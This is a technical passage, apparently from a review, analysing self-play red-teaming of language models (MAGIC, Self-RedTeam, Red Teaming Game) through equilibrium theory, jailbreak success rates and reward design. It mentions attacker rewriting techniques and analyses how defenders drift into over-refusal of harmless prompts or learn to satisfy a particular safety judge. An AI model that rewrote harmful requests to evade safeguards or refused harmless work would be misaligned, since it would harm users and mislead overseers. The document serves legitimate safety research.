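MAGIC, which Wen and colleagues released in February 2026 and presented at ICML that year, uses subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender's reply must be best for every possible prompt:

$$\pi_D^*(\cdot \mid x) \in \arg\max_{\pi_D(\cdot \mid x)} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_D(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The attacker then chooses the policy that earns it the most against this defender.

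Wen and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 assumes that every prompt has a refusal or another safe fallback that scores at least 0. It then follows that every response the defender has any chance of giving also scores at least 0. The proof takes one prompt $x$ at a time:

1. The fallback scores at least 0, so the best available score, $\text{best}(x)$, is at least 0.
2. The defender could average $\text{best}(x)$ by giving a highest-scoring response every time. Its policy is optimal on $x$, so $\text{score}(x) = \text{best}(x)$.
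3. No response scores above $\text{best}(x)$. If the defender sometimes gave a response that scored less, its average would fall below $\text{best}(x)$. Every response it gives must therefore score exactly $\text{best}(x)$.

The third step extends the guarantee from the average to each response. In the cleaning-products example, the best score is 1 and the defender averages only 0.2, so its policy isn't optimal. A subgame-perfect defender would have to give a response that scores 1 every time.

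The same step also rules out blanket refusal, although Wen and colleagues state the theorem only for safety. If some safe answer to $x$ scores above 0, refusing is not a best response, so the defender can never refuse $x$. In the two-prompt game, the defender must therefore refuse H and answer B. In general, a defender satisfies subgame perfection only if its scores match those of the defender that La Malfa and colleagues call an oracle.

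Subgame perfection rules out an always-refuse defender only if the judge rewards useful answers. If the judge gives 0 to every safe response, a refusal ties with the best answer on every prompt, so an always-refuse defender is subgame-perfect. Wen and colleagues assume that the equilibrium is unique or that an arbitrary rule breaks ties, but such a rule could choose refusal.

Wen and colleagues describe Liu and colleagues' game as a simultaneous-move game, but in both games the defender reads the prompt before it replies. The two theorems differ because Wen and colleagues require an optimal reply to every prompt.

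The proof of Theorem 3.2 relies only on that requirement. It never uses the attacker's policy or reward, so any defender that gave the best response to every prompt would have the same guarantee, even if it had never faced an attacker. In Theorem 1, by contrast, safety extends to prompts the attacker doesn't currently send because the attacker is free to switch to them.

The table compares the two kinds of equilibrium in a game with at least one malicious prompt. The harmless prompt is the one about cleaning products, where the best answer earns 1. Each figure, taken separately, is the highest rate the condition allows.

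| Condition on the defender | Unsafe responses to a malicious prompt | Unsafe responses to the harmless prompt | Refusals of the harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Nash equilibrium | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Nash equilibrium to within 0.05 | 10% | 55% | 100% |
| Exact subgame-perfect equilibrium | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Within 0.05 of the best score on every prompt | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |

The guarantee in the last row is much better than the one in the second, but much harder to achieve. The defender must be nearly optimal on every possible prompt, including prompts that never appear in training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using the prompts it receives, so performance on other prompts depends on how well the model generalises. Wen and colleagues call the exact equilibrium generally intractable for large language models and try to approximate it.

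### How Wen and colleagues train MAGIC

MAGIC uses separate models for the attacker and defender. Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned the attacker to rewrite harmful requests, because an ordinary safety-trained model often refused to do so. The training data included 8,800 rewrites of 440 harmful requests, covering 20 techniques such as role play, slang, misspelling and translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the reasoning behind each rewrite. The data also included 20,000 harmless prompts that a different model had rewritten to look like attacks.

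The two models then take turns learning, switching every 15 training steps. Half of their 30,000 seed prompts are harmful and half are harmless. When the defender is learning, the attacker stays fixed and rewrites a seed, and the defender produces four responses. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes responses that score above the group's average more likely. When the attacker is learning, the defender stays fixed and the attacker learns from four rewrites of each seed.

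Comparing several responses to the same prompt pushes the defender towards the best reply to that prompt, which fits the definition of subgame perfection well. But it does this only for the prompts that this attacker writes from these seeds.

MAGIC uses Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, as the judge during training. The defender gains 1 for a safe response and loses 1 for an unsafe one. It also gains 0.5 for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses 0.5 for doing the opposite. The defender therefore gets 1.5 for safely answering a harmless prompt and 0.5 for refusing it. MAGIC's results depend on both this reward and the training method, so they can't show how much the choice of equilibrium concept contributes.

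### Safety results

Wen and colleagues compared MAGIC with Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-7B, using Qwen3Guard to judge the responses. WildGuardTest is another public test of model safety, and XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts written to detect over-refusal.

| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildGuardTest jailbreaks | 36.5% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak jailbreaks | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
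| Benign compliance, XSTest | 94.0% | 90.4% | 94.5% |
| Benign compliance, WildJailbreak lookalikes | 99.2% | 98.0% | 96.8% |

MAGIC is far safer than either alternative on these tests, but one in five WildJailbreak attacks still works. Under Theorem 3.2, none would.

Other attack methods succeed more often. Wen and colleagues tested several automated jailbreak methods on 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The strongest, AutoDAN-turbo, succeeded on 54.7% of the requests against the MAGIC defender, compared with 75% against the original model. In multi-turn conversations, at least one of ten attack strategies worked against the defender for 85.4% of harmful requests, down from 94.9% for the original model.

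These results are hard to reconcile with Wen and colleagues' remark that the game gradually stabilises and reaches an equilibrium. They base this remark on tests that pit attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. Such tests can show that MAGIC's own attacker has stopped improving, but the AutoDAN-turbo result shows that better attacks were still available.

The measured rate of harmful responses also depends heavily on the judge. Wen and colleagues used two judges on the original 7B model's responses to the plain HarmBench requests and got similar rates, 24.1% with Qwen3Guard and 25.6% with GPT-4o. For the MAGIC defender, the rate on these requests was 1.9% with Qwen3Guard but 13.4% in a separate test with GPT-4o. Wen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's finer scoring scale explains such gaps. The defender may also have learned to avoid responses that Qwen3Guard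 flags. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Self-RedTeam defender has a similar gap (4.7% with Qwen3Guard and 19.4% with GPT-4o), and Liu and colleagues' main training runs used a different judge, WildGuard.

### Over-refusal results

Wen and colleagues conclude that MAGIC's safety gains don't come from excessive refusal. The 7B results support this, but the 14B results are less favourable. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 58.3% to 7.6%, but compliance on XSTest also fell, from 93.6% to 88.8%, or 12 more refusals among its 250 harmless prompts. Compliance on WildJailbreak's harmless lookalike prompts fell from 100% to 94.4%.

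A defender can answer far fewer prompts of a kind that its training left out. In one of their comparisons, they trained a version of the 7B defender without an attacker, using only plain harmful and plain harmless prompts. It answered 99.6% of XSTest's plain harmless prompts but only 49.6% of the lookalikes, which its training had not included. A Llama model trained the same way answered 96.4% of the plain harmless prompts and 51.2% of the lookalikes.

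Adding an attacker that rewrote the prompts but never learned raised the 7B model's compliance on the lookalikes to 91.6%, but compliance on XSTest dropped to 81.2%. When the attacker also learned, compliance was 96.8% on the lookalikes and 94.5% on XSTest. However, this model was somewhat easier to jailbreak. Attacks on WildJailbreak succeeded 19.8% of the time, compared with 12.7% for the model trained with the fixed attacker.

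## Predicting where training settles

In the two-prompt game, the defender can be at equilibrium while answering the harmless prompt B at any rate from 0% to 100%, so its final rate depends on how much it learns to answer B before the attacker stops asking it. The defender learns this only from rounds in which the attacker asks B. The attacker loses a point every time the defender answers B well, so it learns to ask B less often.

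### Two players learning at once

Replicator dynamics is a simple learning model from evolutionary biology. A player uses a plan more often when it earns more than the player's current average and less often when it earns less, and the plan's share changes in proportion to the difference. The calculation below uses this model as an illustration and is not a published result about language models.

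Suppose the defender already refuses the harmful prompt H and only has to choose whether to answer B. Let $c$ be the chance that the defender answers B, $u$ the chance that the attacker asks B, and $k$ the defender's learning rate divided by the attacker's.

Answering B earns the defender $u$ on average, refusing it earns 0, and the defender's current mix earns $cu$. Answering is therefore better than the mix by $u(1-c)$. For the attacker, asking B earns $-c$, asking H earns 0, and the mix earns $-cu$, so asking B is worse than the mix by $c(1-u)$. The two chances change at these rates:

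$$\frac{dc}{dt} = k\,c(1-c)\,u, \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = -u(1-u)\,c.$$

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time:

$$\frac{dc}{du} = -k\,\frac{1-c}{1-u}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dc}{1-c} = -k\,\frac{du}{1-u}.$$

Integrating both sides shows that $\ln(1-c) + k\ln(1-u)$ never changes. Equivalently,

$$(1-c)(1-u)^k \;\text{ stays constant.}$$

Since $c$ never falls, the attacker always has a reason to ask B less, and $u$ shrinks towards 0. The final refusal rate is therefore

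$$1 - c_{\text{final}} = (1-c_0)(1-u_0)^k,$$

where $c_0$ and $u_0$ are the starting values. If the defender starts by answering B 10% of the time and the attacker starts by asking it half the time, then with equal learning rates the final refusal rate is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. Compliance stops at 55%. If the defender learns at a quarter of the attacker's speed, compliance stops at about 24%.

| Starting share of B | Defender learns at a quarter of the attacker's speed | Equal speeds | Defender learns four times as fast |
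|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 19% | 41% |
| 50% | 24% | 55% | 94% |
| 90% | 49% | 91% | over 99% |

The table gives final compliance for a defender that starts at 10%. All nine outcomes are exact equilibria.

A lower starting compliance makes little difference. With equal speeds and $u_0 = 0.5$, a defender that initially answers B once in 1,000 times still ends up answering it about 50% of the time. While the defender refuses B almost every time, the attacker loses almost nothing by asking it, so it keeps asking B until the defender begins to answer. However, a defender that never answers B has no successful answers to learn from and stays at 0.

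Replicator dynamics stops short of the subgame-perfect equilibrium that Wen and colleagues require, in which the defender always answers B.

### Policy gradient gets there, but very slowly

Language models usually learn by some form of policy gradient. In the simplest version, the model keeps a numerical score for each action, a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and training moves the scores in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Applied to the same game, this gives

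$$\frac{dc}{dt} = k\,c^2(1-c)^2\,u, \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = -u^2(1-u)^2\,c.$$

The extra factors slow changes in the probability of any action that the player rarely chooses. Under replicator dynamics, the attacker's use of B shrinks exponentially, so the defender gets only a finite amount of practice on B, however long training runs. Under policy gradient, B's share eventually falls only in inverse proportion to training time, so the total practice on B grows without limit and compliance does approach 100%.

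Dividing one equation by the other again gives a quantity that stays constant:

$$F(c) + k\,F(u), \qquad \text{where} \qquad F(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{1-p}.$$

As $u$ approaches 0, $F(u)$ falls without limit, so $F(c)$ must rise without limit, which happens only if $c$ approaches 1. From the same start as before ($c = 0.1$, $u = 0.5$, equal speeds), the formula gives the attacker's use of B at each level of compliance:

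| Defender's compliance | How often the attacker still asks B |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 prompt in 10 |
| 75% | 1 prompt in 180 |
| 90% | 1 prompt in 216,000 |
| 95% | 1 prompt in 10 billion |

Late in training, the remaining refusal rate after time $t$ is roughly $1/(k \ln t)$, so halving it requires roughly squaring the training time. A real run samples finitely many prompts, so it would stop encountering B long before compliance reached 95%.

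Many training methods also rescale the rewards. Liu and colleagues divide each role's learning signal by its standard deviation, which keeps the updates large when rewards are small. In the purely zero-sum game, this wouldn't change the table. Each player's reward is the negative of the other's, so both have the same standard deviation and rescaling speeds up both players by the same factor.

### When learning to refuse H affects B

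In these calculations, compliance with B can only rise, because the defender's reply to one prompt has no effect on its reply to the other. In a language model, the same parameters produce both replies, and learning to refuse harmful prompts can make the model refuse harmless ones too.

Some training runs show such a change. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa and colleagues trained defenders by self-play in multi-turn conversations. On WildJailbreak, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.4% to 6.7% for a Qwen model and from 0.1% to 10.6% for a Gemma model. The Gemma figure is an average of three checkpoints (saved versions of the model) that vary widely (standard deviation 6.6 percentage points). On held-out prompts from the same collection as the training prompts, refusals rose by 0.3 points for Qwen and 5.8 for Gemma.

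An extreme case shows how training could produce an always-refuse defender. Suppose the attacker disguises H and B so well that the defender can't tell them apart and must answer both with the same probability $q$. Answering earns 1 when the prompt is B and −1 when it is H, so the defender's average reward is

$$V = q\,\big(u - (1-u)\big) = q(2u-1).$$

If the defender ever answers, the attacker does better by sending H. Once the attacker sends H more than half the time, answering earns the defender less on average than refusing, and its probability of answering, $q$, starts to fall. Under replicator dynamics, $q$ goes to 0 even if the defender starts by answering 90% of the time. Refusing everything is the defender's only equilibrium policy, since with any positive $q$, an attacker that sends only H could push the defender's reward below 0.

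Real models fall between these two cases. They recognise some harmless prompts easily and confuse others with attacks, so training could make them refuse more of the harmless prompts that look suspicious without changing how they respond to ordinary requests.

### A penalty for drifting from a reference model

A penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the starting model, also affects where training settles. In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues divide the current model's probability for each token by the reference model's and take the logarithm. They add up these logarithms, multiply the sum by a weight $\beta$, and subtract the result from the reward. Averaged over responses to a prompt, the sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two models behave identically and grows as they move apart.

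For a given prompt $x$, the policy that earns the most after the penalty is

$$\pi_D(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The optimal defender therefore starts from the reference model's probabilities and shifts them towards responses with higher rewards. A smaller $\beta$ allows a larger shift. In the two-prompt game, the odds of answering B equal the reference model's odds multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$.

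If the reference answers B 10% of the time, its odds of answering are 1 to 9. At $\beta = 0.2$, the multiplier is about 148 and the optimal compliance is 94%. At $\beta = 1$, the multiplier is about 2.7 and the optimal compliance is 23%.

These figures don't depend on how often the attacker asks B, because the reward and the penalty both arise only when it does. But the defender stops moving towards the optimum if the attacker stops asking B. Giving the attacker its own penalty prevents this. If the attacker's reference asks B half the time and both players have the same penalty weight, the attacker still asks B 0.9% of the time at $\beta = 0.2$ and 44% of the time at $\beta = 1$.

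The penalised game has only one equilibrium if there are finitely many prompts and responses, each player has its own penalty, and both reference models give every option some probability. The attacker's penalty keeps every prompt in use, since dropping one completely is never optimal. The formula above then determines the defender's reply to each prompt, whatever the attacker's mix of prompts. With those replies fixed, the attacker also has exactly one optimal policy. This argument assumes that each player can set its probabilities freely, but a neural network may be unable to represent the optimum, or training may fail to find it.

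This unique equilibrium is generally not an equilibrium of the original game. If the reference model complies with H 10% of the time, the penalised defender still complies 0.07% of the time at $\beta = 0.2$ and 3.9% of the time at $\beta = 1$. The penalty removes the ambiguity about B but makes the defender somewhat less safe.

The result also depends on which prompts the developer uses to measure drift. Suppose the penalty on B applies at full strength however often the attacker asks B, as it might if the developer measured drift on a fixed list of prompts. The reward for answering B then shrinks as the attacker asks it less often, but the penalty doesn't. With the same references and $\beta = 0.2$ for both players, compliance settles at about 25% instead of 94%. Reducing both weights to 0.05 lowers it further, to about 17%, because the attacker is freer to stop asking B.

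Assuming a reference model that refuses 90% of harmless prompts is pessimistic, since the original Qwen2.5-7B answered about 99% of the harmless lookalikes in Wen and colleagues' tests. If the reference answers that many, either kind of penalty would keep a defender answering nearly all of them.

### Choosing an equilibrium through the reference

*Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026) tests whether a developer can use the reference policy to choose among equilibria. It uses small games whose equilibria can be calculated exactly, including Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which the first player can bluff with the lowest card at any rate from 0 to 1/3 in equilibrium.

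Leal set the reference to the equilibrium he wanted, trained with a penalty for moving away from it, and periodically moved the reference towards the current policy. Across five games, the final policy differed from the requested probability by 0.007 on average. To test whether the reference or the starting point determined the result, he started one player in Kuhn poker at a bluffing rate of 0.05 with a reference of 0.30, and it finished at 0.30. When he swapped the two values, it finished at 0.05.

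The method has limits even in such small games. The final policies remained clearly exploitable when the reference was fixed and wasn't itself an equilibrium. In one of the games, too large a step size produced policies close to equilibrium but scattered across the range of equilibria. A developer who measured only distance from equilibrium would have judged these runs successful.

Leal's results suggest that a useful reference can lead to a useful equilibrium. He proposes that training selects the equilibrium closest to the reference, with each decision weighted by how often play reaches it. He found that this rule held approximately but didn't prove it. The rule gives no prediction for B when the attacker never asks it, because the reply to B then has no weight. Language models are also far larger than his games. Their training usually starts from the reference, so the effect of the reference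 is hard to separate from the effect of the starting point.

### Training may go round in circles

Self-play doesn't always settle. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who favours rock teaches the opponent to play paper, which teaches the first player to play scissors, and so on. Leal cites 2018 work by Mertikopoulos and colleagues and by Bailey and Piliouras on this kind of cycling in simple self-play.

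A small change to the disguised-prompt example produces the same behaviour in red-teaming. Suppose again that the defender can't tell H from B, but the judge now gives it 1 point for refusing H or answering B and takes away 1 point for doing the opposite. The average reward becomes

$$V = (2q-1)(2u-1).$$

When the defender mostly refuses, the attacker gains by asking B. The defender then learns to answer more, so the attacker switches to H and the defender goes back to refusing. With equal learning rates, replicator dynamics keeps $q(1-q)\,u(1-u)$ constant, so the two players' strategies follow a closed loop. If the defender starts at 10% compliance and the attacker asks B half the time, compliance swings between 10% and 90% forever. With discrete training steps instead of continuous learning, the swings grow.

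In this example, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each option with equal probability. They never reach it, but their average behaviour over a full loop matches it exactly. Many convergence theorems for zero-sum games concern such averages. Julia Robinson proved an early one in 1951 for fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the opponent's average past behaviour.

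The reasoning behind many of these results is short. Suppose that, looking back over a training run, neither player could have earned more than $\varepsilon$ extra per round by using one fixed policy throughout. Let $\bar V$ be the defender's average reward during the run, and let $\bar\pi_A$ and $\bar\pi_D$ be the players' average policies. Then

$$\max_{\pi_D} V(\bar\pi_A, \pi_D) \;\leq\; \bar V + \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{\pi_A} V(\pi_A, \bar\pi_D) \;\geq\; \bar V - \varepsilon.$$

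The two bounds are $2\varepsilon$ apart, so neither player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by switching away from the average policies, but this guarantee does not apply to the final policies.

To use the average defender, a developer could keep earlier versions of the model and choose one at random for each exchange. Averaging their parameters would generally produce a different policy. Another option is to train a separate network to imitate past behaviour. *Energy as a Concealable State in Adversarial UAV Patrolling* (2026) does this in a game between a patrolling drone and an attacker. Ordinary reinforcement learning cycled, so each player had one network that learned to respond to the opponent and another that learned to copy the player's own past best responses. The second network supplied the approximate equilibrium policy.

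A penalty for moving away from a reference policy can also stop the cycling, but training can reach an equilibrium of the original game only if the reference moves. In experiments on Leduc poker, another small card game, *GARIP* (2026) reports that naive self-play cycled, while a method with a fixed reference levelled off at the equilibrium of the penalised game. The paper's own method, which uses a running average of past policies as the reference, converged fastest but came close to equilibrium in only 64% of the settings tested.

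Wallace and colleagues call GPT-Red's self-play training "healthy and stable" and track both the attacker's success rate and the defenders' robustness over a run. Curves of these two measures would show large swings, but a level curve, as with MAGIC, may mean only that the attacker has stopped finding new attacks.

### Exploitability

A more direct measure of distance from equilibrium is *exploitability*, the total amount that the two players could gain if each switched to a best response while the other stayed the same:

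$$\text{Expl}(\pi_A, \pi_D) = \max_{\pi_D'} V(\pi_A, \pi_D') \;-\; \min_{\pi_A'} V(\pi_A', \pi_D).$$

The current reward $V(\pi_A, \pi_D)$ cancels out when the two gains are added. Exploitability is 0 exactly when the pair is at equilibrium. The reasoning behind the earlier safety bound for approximate equilibria also gives a bound in terms of exploitability:

$$\text{score}(x) \;\geq\; -\text{Expl}(\pi_A, \pi_D) \quad \text{for every prompt } x.$$

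With an exploitability of 0.05, a defender can give unsafe responses to a malicious prompt at most 5% of the time.

No attacker can exploit an always-refuse defender, because it earns the game's value of 0 against every attacker. If the current attacker asks only malicious prompts, the pair's exploitability is also 0. If the attacker asks harmless prompts 5% of the time, the pair's exploitability is 0.05, but that comes from the attacker's poor choice of prompts. A defender that answers every harmless prompt but complies with 1 in 20 malicious requests adds 0.05 to its pair's exploitability. A developer who selected defenders by exploitability alone would therefore prefer the one that refuses everything.

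### How the Red Teaming Game used exploitability

Ma and colleagues used exploitability to track progress in the Red Teaming Game. Each iteration of their method adds one attacker and one defender to the two populations, in four steps:

1. Train a new attacker against defenders drawn from the current population, with a bonus for attacks that differ from earlier ones.
2. Train a new defender against the attacker population in the same way.
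3. Add both models to their populations and score the missing attacker-defender pairings.
4. Calculate an equilibrium of the table of scores. The result is a probability for each model, which determines how often later training uses it as an opponent.

The result is a mixture of models on each side. Ma and colleagues prove that their method converges to an approximate equilibrium, under conditions that include gradually removing the diversity bonus. Their proof treats the method as a form of fictitious play, so it also applies to a mixture built up over training, not to the last model.

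Every model in the experiment had 3 billion parameters. Each dialogue had three rounds, in which the first prompt came from a dataset and the attacker wrote the other two. A separately trained model scored the toxicity of each exchange, with positive scores for harmful content and negative for safe content. Exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 after 15 iterations. These figures are in the same units as the toxicity scores, so the safety bound above doesn't convert them into a rate of harmful responses. For comparison, average toxicity scores in the team's later attacks on open models ranged from about −15 to +8.

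Attack success on the opening prompts fell from 52% to 1%. On the prompts that the trained attackers wrote in later rounds, it was still about 10% at the end. The attackers had also improved, with the last one raising attack success against the original defender from 40% to 70%.

Ma and colleagues interpret the fall in exploitability as evidence that their method found the equilibrium. The remaining exploitability of 0.8 and the 10% success rate suggest that the method got closer to the equilibrium but did not reach it. The measured exploitability may also be an underestimate, since the search for a best response can miss better attacks.

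The scores in the table varied most in the middle of training and less towards the end. Ma and colleagues compare this pattern to a spinning top. In the wide middle, many policies beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, and near the tip the policies are stronger and cycle less. They take this as support for training against a varied population, since a model that beats its latest opponent may still lose to an earlier one.

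The defender's reward in this game depended on toxicity and attack diversity, not on whether its replies were useful. Ma and colleagues therefore measured helpfulness separately, using ordinary instructions and another reward model. They found that safety training reduced helpfulness, and that dialogues of three to five rounds balanced helpfulness and safety better than dialogues of one or two. They regard some loss of instruction-following ability as unavoidable.

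## Setting rewards so that blanket refusal loses

Unlike Ma and colleagues, Liu and colleagues reward the defender for answering harmless prompts. The game they train therefore differs from the one in their theorem. In the trained game, always refusing is not an equilibrium policy, at least when the judge labels everything correctly.

### The reward in Self-RedTeam

Two parts of the reward depend on the judge's labels for the prompt and the response:

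- The harm term gives the defender $r_{\text{harm}}$ for a harmless response and takes away the same amount for a harmful one.
- The refusal term gives the defender $r_{\text{refusal}}$ for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and takes away the same amount for doing the opposite.

The attacker receives the negative of both, so it benefits when the defender refuses a harmless prompt or gives a harmful response. The table sets both sizes to 1 for illustration.

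| Prompt | Response | Harm term | Refusal term | Defender's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Replies safely without refusing | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Answers safely | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Gives a harmful answer | −1 | +1 | 0 |

In the theorem's game, a refusal earns 0 on every prompt, but here it earns 2 on a harmful prompt and 0 on a harmless one.

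Two rows could favor the wrong reply. In one, the defender gives a harmful reply to a harmless prompt, such as answering a question about cleaning products with instructions for making a toxic gas, and earns as much as it would by refusing. If $r_{\text{refusal}}$ were larger than $r_{\text{harm}}$, the harmful reply would earn more than the refusal, so it is safer to make $r_{\text{harm}}$ larger. In the other, the defender gives a safe reply to a harmful prompt. A supportive answer to someone who asks how to hurt themselves could score 2 points less than a bare refusal if the judge labels the request harmful and doesn't count the answer as a refusal.

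### The two-prompt game with the new reward

With both sizes still at 1, the four plans earn the following.

| Defender's plan | Attacker asks H | Attacker asks B |
|---|---|---|
| RR: refuse both | 2 | 0 |
| RC: refuse H, answer B | 2 | 2 |
| CR: answer H, refuse B | −2 | 0 |
| CC: answer both | −2 | 2 |

RC earns 2 against any attacker, and no plan earns more, so the value of the game is 2. A defender that refuses H but answers B only with probability $c$ earns $2c$ against an attacker that asks only B, which is less than 2 unless $c = 1$. RC is therefore the defender's only equilibrium policy. The attacker can ask H and B in any proportion, because it loses 2 on both prompts.

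The reward terms don't have to be equal in size. Answering B earns $2r_{\text{refusal}}$ more than refusing it, so any positive refusal term is enough to make RC beat RR. If the refusal term is 0, RR and RC again earn the same on both prompts.

The result extends to any finite number of prompts. With an accurate judge, every prompt has some reply that earns the highest possible reward, $r_{\text{harm}} + r_{\text{refusal}}$, so this is also the value of the game. An equilibrium defender must score at least the value on every prompt, so every response it gives must earn the maximum. A Nash equilibrium of this game is therefore as strict for the defender as the subgame-perfect equilibrium that Wen and colleagues use. The theorem's game allowed many different equilibrium defenders because the best score was 0 on malicious prompts and higher on other prompts, so an equilibrium defender could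 score below the best on those other prompts.

Under these rewards, approximate equilibria also limit how often the defender errs. If neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching strategies, the defender scores at least $2 - 2\varepsilon$ on every prompt. It loses 2 points each time it refuses B and 4 each time it gives a harmful answer to H, so with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it can refuse B at most 10% of the time and comply with H at most 5% of the time. In the theorem's game, even an exact equilibrium doesn't limit refusals of B.

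A vague or mistaken reply to B still earns the full 2 points if the judge classifies it as harmless and not a refusal. Liu and colleagues train on ordinary conversations alongside the game to protect answer quality.

### Harmless seeds and the refusal term need each other

Liu and colleagues include harmless seeds to rule out blanket refusal, which addresses part of La Malfa and colleagues' criticism. The always-refuse equilibrium in that criticism undermines the theorem as an argument for a useful defender, but it doesn't describe what training with harmless seeds rewards.

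Self-RedTeam's 26,000 seed prompts are half harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites half of each group, and the rest go to the defender unchanged. A quarter of the defender's prompts are therefore harmless requests that the attacker can't change or withhold. In the theorem's game, by contrast, the attacker learns to stop asking B, which leaves the defender no incentive to answer it.

Neither measure works alone. The next table gives the average rewards of the always-refuse plan and RC, assuming the rewritten prompts keep their labels and both reward sizes are 1.

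| Seeds | Reward | Refuse everything | Refuse H, answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful | Harm term only | 1 | 1 |
| All harmful | Harm and refusal terms | 2 | 2 |
| Half harmless | Harm term only | 1 | 1 |
| Half harmless | Harm and refusal terms | 1 | 2 |

Without harmless seeds, the defender never gets a prompt it should answer. Even with those seeds, the reward needs the refusal term, because otherwise refusing a harmless prompt counts as just another harmless response.

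The refusal term also changes what the attacker learns if it is free to choose between H and B. Take the replicator dynamics from before, with a defender that already refuses H. Asking B now earns the attacker $2(1-c)$ more than asking H, so it asks B more often as long as the defender sometimes refuses it. With $u$ as the share of B and $k$ as the defender's relative learning rate,

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = 2k\,c(1-c)\,u, \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = 2u(1-u)(1-c),$$

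and $c(1-u)^k$ stays constant. Both quantities rise until $c$ reaches 1. If the defender starts by answering B 10% of the time, the attacker starts by asking it half the time, and both learn at the same speed, compliance rises towards 100% and B's share towards 95%. From the same start in the theorem's game, compliance stopped at 55%.

Self-RedTeam's attacker has to learn this incentive from its rewards, because its written instructions for harmless seeds tell it to draw out harmful responses and don't list a refusal as a way to win.

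### Why the full game is no longer zero-sum

Training also includes the format and intent rewards that the theorem leaves out. The player gains or loses a fixed amount for each. The attacker's intent reward, which Liu and colleagues call revision faithfulness, depends on whether the judge gives the rewritten prompt the same label as the seed. This reward keeps the mix of prompts balanced, which reduces over-refusal.

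The harm and refusal terms cancel when the two players' rewards are added, but these extra terms don't:

$$R_A + R_D = R_{A,\text{format}} + R_{D,\text{format}} + R_{A,\text{revision}}.$$

If each extra term has size 1, the players' rewards sum to 3 when both follow the format and the attacker keeps the seed's label, and to −3 when they fail at all three. Both players can therefore gain at once. Equilibria can then have different values, and swapping policies between them may not give another equilibrium.

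The faithfulness term keeps the two players' rewards from summing to zero, but this matters little because the term depends only on what the attacker writes. Subtracting the same amount from the defender's reward would cancel the term from the sum. It wouldn't change the defender's decisions, since the defender can't affect the amount subtracted, so the equilibria would stay the same. This is also true of the attacker's format reward.

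The defender's format reward is different because the defender writes its reply after reading the prompt. If this reward were subtracted from the attacker's reward, the attacker would have a new reason to look for prompts that make the defender break the format. But the defender can use the required format both to refuse and to answer, so this reward gives it no reason to prefer either.

Liu and colleagues treat the extra terms as limits on the players' policies and argue that large enough penalties keep the resulting error bounded. But their core reward still includes the refusal term, so the theorem's conditions do not hold as stated. In the example above, a harmful answer to a harmless prompt scores 0, which is a safe score under the theorem. The stronger argument from the maximum reward rules out such answers, but only if the judge is accurate.

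The size of the faithfulness reward affects whether the attacker gains by turning a harmless seed into a harmful request. If the attacker keeps the request harmless and the defender answers it, the attacker loses 2 points in the competitive part of the game. If it makes the request harmful instead, and a share $s$ of such requests succeed, it averages $4s - 2$ points. That is $4s$ more than it would get by staying faithful, but it loses $2r_{\text{revision}}$ in faithfulness reward. With $r_{\text{revision}} = 1$, the attacker gets a higher total reward by being unfaithful once more than half of its harmful requests succeed.

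A weak defender therefore gives the attacker an incentive to corrupt the harmless seeds, which leaves the defender with less practice at answering. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, faithfulness dropped markedly (they give a figure of about 60%). In self-play, this incentive should weaken as the defender improves, and the unchanged harmless seeds limit the harm until then.

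### What happens when the judge is wrong

So far we have assumed that the judge makes no mistakes. Now consider a group of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the defender can't tell apart from one another. The judge labels a share $p$ of these prompts harmful. If the defender answers them, the judge labels a share $h$ of the answers harmful. For now, suppose the judge always recognises a refusal.

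The defender's average reward for refusing is

$$r_{\text{harm}} + (2p-1)\,r_{\text{refusal}}.$$

The harm term is always positive because the judge never finds a refusal harmful. The refusal term is positive for the share $p$ of prompts with a "harmful" label and negative for the rest. The average reward for answering is

$$(1-2h)\,r_{\text{harm}} + (1-2p)\,r_{\text{refusal}}.$$

Refusing earns more when $2(2p-1)\,r_{\text{refusal}} > -2h\,r_{\text{harm}}$, which rearranges to

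$$p \;>\; \frac{1}{2} - \frac{r_{\text{harm}}\,h}{2\,r_{\text{refusal}}}.$$

With equal reward sizes and $h = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.4. If the judge correctly labels 59% of these prompts and 80% of the answers, refusing would still earn more reward than answering, so the defender would learn to refuse the whole group.

The table gives the threshold for other cases. MAGIC's reward sizes, 1 for harm and 0.5 for refusal, correspond to the last row.

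| $r_{\text{harm}} / r_{\text{refusal}}$ | 5% of answers labelled harmful | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48.8% | 45% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 47.5% | 40% | 25% |
| 2 | 45% | 30% | 0% |

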